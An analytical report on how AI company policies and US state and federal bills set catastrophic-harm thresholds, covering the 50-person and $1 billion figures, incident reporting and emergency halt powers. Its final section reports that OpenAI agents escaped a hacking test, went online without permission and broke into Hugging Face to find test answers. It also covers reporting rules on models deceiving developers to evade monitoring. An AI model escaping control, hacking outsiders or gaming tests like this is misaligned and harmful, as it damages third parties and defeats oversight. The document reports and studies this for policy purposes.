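The scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, were especially low. Meta's was the highest at 22 per cent. No company stated its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, and none documented a process for choosing one. OpenAI received 10 per cent on the probability criterion because it had quantified severe harm without stating a probability for it.

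The third safety level in Anthropic's May 2025 policy required safeguards that made it highly unlikely that people could consistently get information from a model that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. Terms such as "highly unlikely" and "greatly" refer to a probability and a size without specifying either. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026, so this assessment does not describe its current position.

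In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, Google DeepMind's policy tied its "Critical Capability Levels" to a heightened risk of "severe harm" but defined neither term. It gave no acceptance criteria for misaligned models, on the grounds that the capability levels for misalignment were still exploratory. It did better on security, where it matched capability levels to an outside scale of protection against theft and explained why.

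| Policy | Severe harm | How it becomes a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High and Critical thresholds in three areas |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | Three tiers of capability, some still exploratory |
| Anthropic (May 2025, since replaced) | "Catastrophic harm" | Safety levels that require stronger safeguards |
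| Google DeepMind (as Stelling and colleagues assessed it) | "Severe harm", undefined | Critical Capability Levels |

A policy can put a number on severity without setting a usable capability threshold. xAI defined its limit for misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A draft of its policy also set specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final policy, published in August, left those thresholds out.

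The assessment covers only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague policy could score worse than a careless one with a detailed policy. Its criteria came from earlier work that treats a quantified risk tolerance as good practice, so a company that shares Koessler and colleagues' doubts about the estimates would lose marks for acting on them. Such a company should still explain how it decides what risk is acceptable.

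### Acceptable risk under the EU code

The EU's AI Act calls for proportionate risk management that accounts for both severity and probability. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. In practice, companies still have a lot of discretion over what risk is acceptable.

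OpenAI's governance framework, which is also the public summary of its framework under the code, shows how one signatory uses that discretion. OpenAI looks for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm in all but manipulation, where its methods are still at an early stage. It then uses capability tests to place the model in a tier, and considers whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, with a margin for error.

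OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons and the foreseeable circumstances in which those reasons would no longer hold. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out.

This is more than most companies had promised in 2025, but it doesn't define "acceptable." A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths. HSE's criterion for chemical sites, which uses almost the same death toll, sets the limit at 1 in 5,000 a year.

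### Are unstated probabilities any better than guesses?

Many people distrust risk thresholds for AI because they think the probabilities are guesses. A precise figure can give a biased guess "an added veneer of plausibility" (Koessler and colleagues), and so mislead the public more than admitting ignorance would.

But a company still accepts some probability of catastrophe even if it doesn't state one. When OpenAI requires strong safeguards for a model that helps novices make weapons and fewer for a slightly weaker model, it has in effect judged the weaker model's risk tolerable. That judgement may be just as wrong as a numerical estimate, and outsiders are less likely to find the error. Lipsitch and Inglesby could challenge Fouchier's claimed factor of 100 for quarantine only because he had written it down.

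How accurate a guess needs to be also depends on how far it is from the limit. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.1 per cent, which averages about 1 in 3,700 a year. The extended HSE line allows 1 in 83 billion. The superforecasters' figure is over 20 million times that limit, and the AI experts' forecast of 12 per cent is over 100 million times it. Even if both groups overestimated the danger by a factor of a million, AI would still exceed the limit. This is a better argument against extending the line so far than for banning AI, because the line was made for chemical sites and doesn't account for the benefits AI might bring.

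If the limit were a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100, AI would pass on the superforecasters' estimate and fail on the experts'. The decision would then depend on whom the government believed, so the rule would need to specify which estimate to use when forecasters disagree. It could use the highest credible estimate, much as OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it can't rule that out. This would sometimes hold back a safe and useful model, but using the lowest estimate would sometimes allow the release of a dangerous one.

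While estimates differ this much, Koessler and colleagues are probably right that the estimates should inform capability thresholds and not replace them. But outsiders can't check whether a capability threshold reflects a sensible estimate unless the company publishes that estimate. Stelling and colleagues found no company that published severity and probability scores for its models of how harm could occur.

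## Fifty people or a billion dollars: the thresholds in US AI law

American lawmakers have been about as reluctant as AI companies to state an acceptable probability of catastrophe, but they have readily put numbers on its severity. Two federal proposals and laws in three states now use the same two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Hardly anyone involved seems to have publicly justified them.

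### Where the figures came from

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The "critical harms" it covered included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not define "mass casualties." This omission mattered because the bill would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe but asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. His objections did not include the $500 million figure.

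Partly because of that dispute, state bills shifted from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. One of them was Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which in July 2025 covered risks of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. By September the first figure was 50. The September analysis from the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 changes made since the committee's earlier vote to meet opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. All 13 narrowed the bill. The list omits the change from 100 people to 50, which broadened it. Supporters may have won the lower figure in exchange for the other changes, but that is a guess.

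New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people, and it too would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, which Hochul said would create a common benchmark. Illinois then used the same definition in SB 315, which the law firm Akerman expects to cover perhaps a dozen companies. Consistency is a good reason for New York and Illinois to copy California, since a developer can write one safety plan for all three states, but it doesn't justify California's original choice of 50.

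The two figures are fairly consistent. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, and at that rate $1 billion equals about 77 deaths, between July's 100 and September's 50. This may be a coincidence, and the laws also count serious injuries.

| Measure | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the figures decide | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
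| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Safety duties, ban on release | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Planning and reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Planning and reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Planning and reporting | Enacted in July 2026 |
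| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Protection from lawsuits | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Planning, reporting and halts | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Halts | Not introduced |

### What California's definition covers

The numbers are only part of SB 53's definition, and a risk has to satisfy every other part too.

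The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the law defines neither word. Because the definition covers risks, nobody has to have been hurt. A developer might well treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths as material, although the expected number of deaths is only ten. A certainty of 40 deaths would not qualify, because it falls below the fifty-person threshold.

The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage matters because thieves might steal an unreleased model. The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, so it can be one cause among several.

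An exclusion covers information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same dangerous help.

The law adds deaths and serious injuries together, so 51 serious injuries are enough, but it doesn't define "serious". In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 or 14 people, severely injuring about 50 and sending thousands to hospital. An AI-assisted attack of the same size would only just exceed the threshold if "serious" meant severe, but would far exceed it if "serious" included temporary loss of vision.

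According to the text in AGORA, property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. The July version referred to "damage to rights in money or property", while the final law refers to damage to, or loss of, property. The threshold stayed at $1 billion but probably covers fewer kinds of loss.

Finally, the model must do one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
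2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list excludes many possible disasters. Suppose hospitals let a model set drug doses and it makes a mistake that kills 500 patients in one day. The deaths were unintended, so they would hardly count as murder or assault, and the model was still under the hospitals' control. SB 1047 had also covered conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence, which might have included this case.

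The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a lawfully used military AI system could kill any number of people without creating a catastrophic risk under California law.

### One incident or a course of conduct

The harm must arise "from a single incident". The July version of the bill said "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the narrower wording could change the outcome of some cases.

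In September and October 2001, someone mailed two batches of letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill, well short of the 50-person threshold, but the damage exceeded $1 billion, according to an FBI document. If an AI model had helped to make the anthrax, the July wording would clearly have covered both batches as one course of conduct. Under the final wording, a developer could argue that the batches were two incidents and that neither reached $1 billion alone.

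The difference would be larger for theft. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent stole $5 million from each of 300 companies, or $1.5 billion in total. A prosecutor would treat the thefts as one scheme, but the developer's lawyers would argue that they were 300 separate incidents.

Some limit of this kind is necessary because otherwise a developer would have to add up every small harm its model might contribute to over many years, and nearly any widely used product would eventually reach 50 serious injuries. Bostrom's definition has this problem, since in theory it lets someone add up deaths from smoking over two centuries. The clause also helps a developer know which risks to plan for. But the July wording also had these advantages, because unrelated accidents don't form a scheme. Another solution would be to count all related harm within a fixed period, such as 90 days, though neither version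 would count slow harms.

### Would NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage have counted?

No AI incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts. Two earlier computer disasters can show what kinds of events would meet that threshold.

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread around the world within hours and permanently scrambled data on the computers it reached. The White House assessed the damage at more than $10 billion, a figure that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to Wired. Wired's estimates for individual companies included $870 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk.

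On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count, when it distributed a faulty update. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost US Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million.

Both totals are far above $1 billion, but much of that was lost business, such as cancelled flights, which may not count as property damage. NotPetya would probably pass the test, because it destroyed data and made thousands of machines unusable, and Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The CrowdStrike outage might not, because the computers worked again once technicians had removed the faulty file. CrowdStrike's shareholders lost more than $25 billion on paper within about two weeks, but that would be excluded as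 a loss of equity value.

| | NotPetya | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss | More than $10 billion | $5.4 billion for part of the Fortune 500 |
| Over $1 billion in property damage? | Probably | Doubtful |
| One incident? | Probably, if one release counts as one incident | Yes |
| Covered by SB 53 if an AI had done it unsupervised? | Yes | No |
| Covered by SB 53 if an AI had only helped people do it? | No | No |

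The last two rows matter more than the amounts. If an unsupervised AI agent had written and released the faulty CrowdStrike update by mistake, SB 53 would not cover it, however much damage it did, because a bad update is not an attack, one of the listed crimes or an escape from control. If Russian officers had used an AI model to write NotPetya, SB 53 would not cover that either, because people would have directed the attack and the law covers help for human attackers only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A July 2025 version of the bill covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The FRONTIER Act partly restores this coverage by adding "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons, as long as the assistance is not publicly available.

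A billion dollars is a fairly ordinary loss for a natural disaster. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 27 weather and climate disasters in the United States in 2024 that each cost at least that much. The figure therefore seems reasonable for deciding what a safety plan should cover, though hardly anyone would call a loss of that size catastrophic for the country.

### The numbers that officials can change

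Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, on 23 July 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a longer draft. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely follows the state laws. In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill might be ready for a vote in December.

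The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds that decide which companies and models the law covers. These are 10^26 operations of training compute and several levels of revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years, considering inflation and improvements in hardware and algorithms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds in US bills to an executive order by President Biden.

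The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute. A dangerous model trained with half the threshold amount of compute would remain outside the law until Congress acted.

No official could change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. California's yearly review of its definitions likewise leaves out the harm figures. There is a good case for leaving such a basic value judgement to elected legislators, but inflation will reduce the real value of the dollar figure. At 3 per cent a year, $1 billion will be worth half as much in about 23 years, so the law will cover smaller incidents. Anthropic's policy framework (June 2026) adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation but adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has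 no such adjustment.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act also includes a general rule for how much risk is acceptable, which the companies' own policies lack. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The level is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

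The bill gives no formula, but the natural reading is that it compares expected values. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. At $13 million each, they amount to $130 million, far less than the benefits, so the model passes.

If the model also has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction, that adds 8,300 expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive, or about $108 billion, and the model fails. If the chance is one in ten million, the added cost is about $11 billion and the model still passes. No evaluator could reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so whether the most dangerous models pass would depend on a guess.

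The harm thresholds also bias the comparison toward benefits, because every benefit counts but only risks above 50 people or $1 billion count as catastrophic. If a model were expected to cause 1,000 separate accidents with 20 victims each, none of the 20,000 victims would count toward the risk. Once the benefits outweighed the risks, this test would not require a developer to add another safeguard, even a very cheap one, whereas Britain's safety regulator would require that safeguard for any risk in its middle category.

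Still, the test allows for a model's benefits, which a fixed limit on risk would not. A model that cures common diseases might justify more risk than one that writes advertisements.

### When crossing the line protects the company

In 2026, Illinois legislators also considered SB 3444, a very different bill that would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

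A lower threshold makes a reporting law stricter for companies, but it would have made SB 3444 more lenient, because the bill would have protected developers in more disasters. If a developer carelessly contributed to 99 deaths, victims could have sued as usual, but at 100 deaths the bill might have blocked their claims. By contrast, victims of a nuclear accident can win compensation more easily if it qualifies as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

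Supporters of such a shield can argue that it gives companies a strong reason to publish safety reports, and that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway. Neither argument explains why the shield should cover only harms above a threshold, and not lesser ones. The Price-Anderson Act addresses the same concern about ruinous claims in nuclear power, but it also provides money for victims.

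The FRONTIER Act has a similar but narrower liability shield. Licensed evaluators would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious physical injury. If an evaluator negligently approved a model that then seriously injured 60 people in one cyberattack, the victims could not sue the evaluator, though they might be able to if there were only 40 of them. The sponsors presumably feared that nobody would evaluate models without protection, but the bill again gives the victims of larger disasters fewer rights.

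### Who could halt a model, and on what finding

California's law gives no official the power to halt a model because of these figures. Without relying on them, the federal government forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* recounts. The FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS Act would both create a formal procedure for halting models. The AEGIS Act is a draft that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices and Politico revealed on 16 October.

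| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Required finding | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the same figures |
| Sources of risk | All those in the bill's definition | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| What it can stop | Development, release or internal use | Release or internal use |
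| Other federal bodies | Can't act on the same grounds | Can't suspend a model |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days after only a preliminary determination. If the danger were too urgent to wait, the developer would get no warning. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need fresh findings. At a hearing the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order, with criminal charges for wilful violations.

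The finding may be easier to make than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is years away. A court might well reject that reading, since it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant.

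The FRONTIER Act also uses the figures to limit government power. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Because it defines catastrophic risk with the same figures, a state could apparently still demand a plan for accidents that injure 30 people but not for those that injure 60.

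### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Many people who had supported AI safety laws attacked the AEGIS draft within days. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argued that, under the draft, the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also objected that the draft's list of three dangers leaves out others, such as AI-powered fraud.

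*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several more detailed criticisms. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, was mainly angry about what Commerce would have to prove. By Calvin's account, officials would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to their explanation. The judge would also have to consider how a halt might harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of letting the model run. Calvin thought the bill would leave Americans less protected than existing law does, partly because it seemed to stop state courts from suspending models themselves.

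Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency halts. Bullock also offered the best argument for a demanding standard, which is that even someone who takes AI risk seriously might want to limit this power if they don't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. A president could invent an emergency to punish a company they disliked, and a judge would be some protection against that.

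Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. thezvi quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the threshold came directly from California law, did not free companies from liability, and did not restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. Cimino thought the power to halt a model needed a safeguard against abuse, but not a standard so strict that officials could never use it in a real emergency. Cimino also accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and promised changes to the sections that override state law.

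Cimino is right about where the figures came from. But California uses them to decide what a company must plan for and report, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may suspend a model. A legislator could accept a threshold of 50 people for planning and reporting but not for suspension. The claim about other tools is harder to assess. Export controls could probably still be used, because Commerce administers them, but Politico reported that the draft explicitly bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model.

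Mowshowitz answers that the figures were always a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher, and that the summer's AI incidents have strengthened the case for lowering them. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that Wiener questioned whether the draft was at least as strong as Anthropic's June framework, which was the company's own condition for a federal law to override state laws. The framework suggested that temporary measures might take effect before a court ruled on them, whereas the draft requires Commerce to go to a judge first.

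The critics' case about the burden of proof is stronger than their case about the number. In January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 airliners after a panel blew out of one in flight. Nobody had died, but a threshold of 50 people would not have prevented the grounding, because a crash would have endangered all 177 people on board. The agency might have been unable to ground the planes, however, if it had first had to prove to a judge that a crash was imminent and that nothing short of grounding would prevent it.

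## A test in practice: the 2026 AI breach that California's law did not cover

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test and confined them to an environment without internet access. The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and OpenAI (2026) called them "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes the attack as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions.

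KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised activity, according to METR, a research organisation that investigated it. California alleges that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
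|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, but its leaders don't grasp what the agents have been doing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and connects its agents to the attack |
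| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material to a public page. They also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own customers' data. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and the known financial harm was small.

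### The four kinds of "critical safety incident"

California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the breach met the law's threshold. The law's text in AGORA lists four kinds of incident. The last column shows how the FRONTIER Act would change them.

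| Kind of incident | Harm or risk SB 53 requires | Did the breach qualify? | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Death or bodily injury | No | No harm required |
| Harm when a catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | Same figures |
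| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No | No harm required |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Same condition |

The clause on loss of control describes the July events best, and the breach falls outside it only because nobody was hurt. The clause would require a developer to tell the state if a model escaped the developer's control and injured one person, but not if the model broke into a thousand companies without injuring anyone.

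The clause on catastrophic risk also fits the agents' conduct, since they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, but the amount of harm is the obstacle. The law defines the risk as one of harm above the two figures, so the more natural reading is that it materialises only when harm exceeds one of them. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read the clause this way in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A lawyer might argue instead that a catastrophic risk can "materialise" in a small way, so that an attack that could have cost $2 billion would count even if it cost $2 million.

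The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. Under it, a developer has to report only if the model used deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, think the breach might meet any one of the conditions but doubt that it meets all of them. Using stolen answers to pass a developer's test looks deceptive, but the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

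They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes a disaster somewhat more feasible, and a break-in that does little financial harm is very different from one that costs $1 billion. The state could reply that OpenAI itself called the breach "unprecedented" and later a "warning shot" for the world. The breach also showed that models would attack a real company without instructions, which is more worrying than a high score on a hacking test. Neither argument settles the matter, because the law doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is "material".

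### Did the exception for evaluations matter?

The law's exception for evaluations is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported. The article said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exception appears only in the clause on deception, so it would not excuse a developer from reporting an injury during a test. It also covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

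OpenAI could argue that a test which rewards models for getting around security controls is bound to elicit attempts to get around the test's own controls. Arnold and Llerena find the opposite view more plausible, since OpenAI apparently never planned for an attack on a real company. The exception makes sense when researchers deliberately tempt a model to lie, because otherwise every successful test would produce a report, but it makes much less sense once the model has attacked an outsider.

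The law didn't clearly apply for three separate reasons, which suggest different remedies. Narrowing the exception for evaluations would have changed little, because the state would still have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Cutting the thresholds to 5 people and $100 million would probably not have made the harm itself reportable. It might have helped indirectly, since it is easier to argue that a breach shows an increased risk of a $100 million loss than of a $1 billion loss. Removing the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the clause on loss of control would have had a much clearer effect.

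The injury conditions were a political choice. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California legislators had narrowed the reporting requirement for hacks to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill at that time also covered potential harm.

### The same facts in Illinois, New York and Congress

New York has since adopted California's approach. Arnold and Llerena report that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so in all three states the breach created no duty to report under three of the definition's clauses and a doubtful one under the fourth. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but the difference matters only if an incident is reportable. Covino and colleagues also think the breach probably fell below all three states' thresholds.

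In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the clause on loss of control reads in full "Loss of control of such model". It does not require injury, damage or increased risk, so the July breach would almost certainly qualify. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred, and a late report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

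However, neither the bill nor SB 53 defines "loss of control". If the phrase covers an agent that uses the internet without permission, OpenAI arguably had something to report in late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows the reporting deadline under each rule, assuming a team's knowledge counts as the company's.

| Rule | If the clock started on 20 July | If it started in late May |
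|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as written | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| SB 53 without the injury condition | 4 August | Mid-June |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Early June |

Given the July dates, neither alternative would have informed the public sooner than OpenAI did. A report in June could have been far more valuable, because it would have reached officials a month before the attack. It is unknown whether it would have prevented anything. California's emergency office can't order a company to stop a test, and the team that noticed the activity in May did not recognise its importance.

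Reporting deadlines also depend on what a company notices. A developer that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, while California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another company's security and expose that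 company's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

This proposal concerns what a model does, and "could" means monitoring would not depend on actual harm. It would also address the problem of companies that don't look for such conduct. But the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring. A company might detect such conduct and still have no duty to tell the state unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

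OpenAI had lobbied against the law, so some people doubted its motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said tougher rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford the extra staff and technology, but that the rules might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the most expensive requirements only to the largest developers, as SB 53 already does with its safety frameworks.

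The request came in the last days of the legislative session. In September Newsom's office told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to revisit it themselves. Wiener had defended the law as strong in July, but by September he was saying Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 instead.

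On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the agencies were to consider whether to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, add outside checks on companies' safety frameworks, and create a way to shut down models in an emergency. Their advice could lead to a special legislative session. The order itself did not change what companies must report.

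### California sues under older laws

On 16 November, the day the recommendations were due, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that don't require 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community.

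California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), calls these "cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

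No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed the suit. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he added that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own models, which SB 53 did not cover either.

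The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI allegedly misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders probably matter more than the penalties.

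SB 53 could still be relevant to the breach. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about doing so. An incident that the reporting clauses don't cover can therefore still be evidence that a developer broke another part of the law.

### Should a near miss be reportable?

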